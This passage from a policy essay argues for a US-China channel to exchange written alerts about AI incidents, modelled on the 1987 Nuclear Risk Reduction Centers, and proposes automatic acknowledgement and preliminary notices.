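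The design of the channel could reduce that problem. A written alert can inform officials even if they wouldn't answer a telephone call or send a reply. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange written notices about missile launches and other military matters. A similar office for AI could acknowledge each alert automatically, so the Americans would know it had arrived and no Chinese official would have to decide whether accepting it looked weak. This would be a poor way to negotiate a ceasefire, but most of the benefit of an early warning comes from the first message.

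A channel can also create a new misunderstanding, because a government that stays silent about an incident may look guilty even if it doesn't yet know that one of its companies was responsible. The two sides could reduce this risk by allowing a preliminary notice, in which a government says only that it is investigating and did not order the act. The notice might be false, but it would commit the government to an account that later evidence could disprove.

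These are reasons to build the channel now, while relations are fairly good and neither country urgently needs it. The burden of building it is small compared with the harm of a mistaken retaliation. The main danger is that leaders will be satisfied with announcing the channel and leave its offices unstaffed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the officials who will send and receive the alerts.
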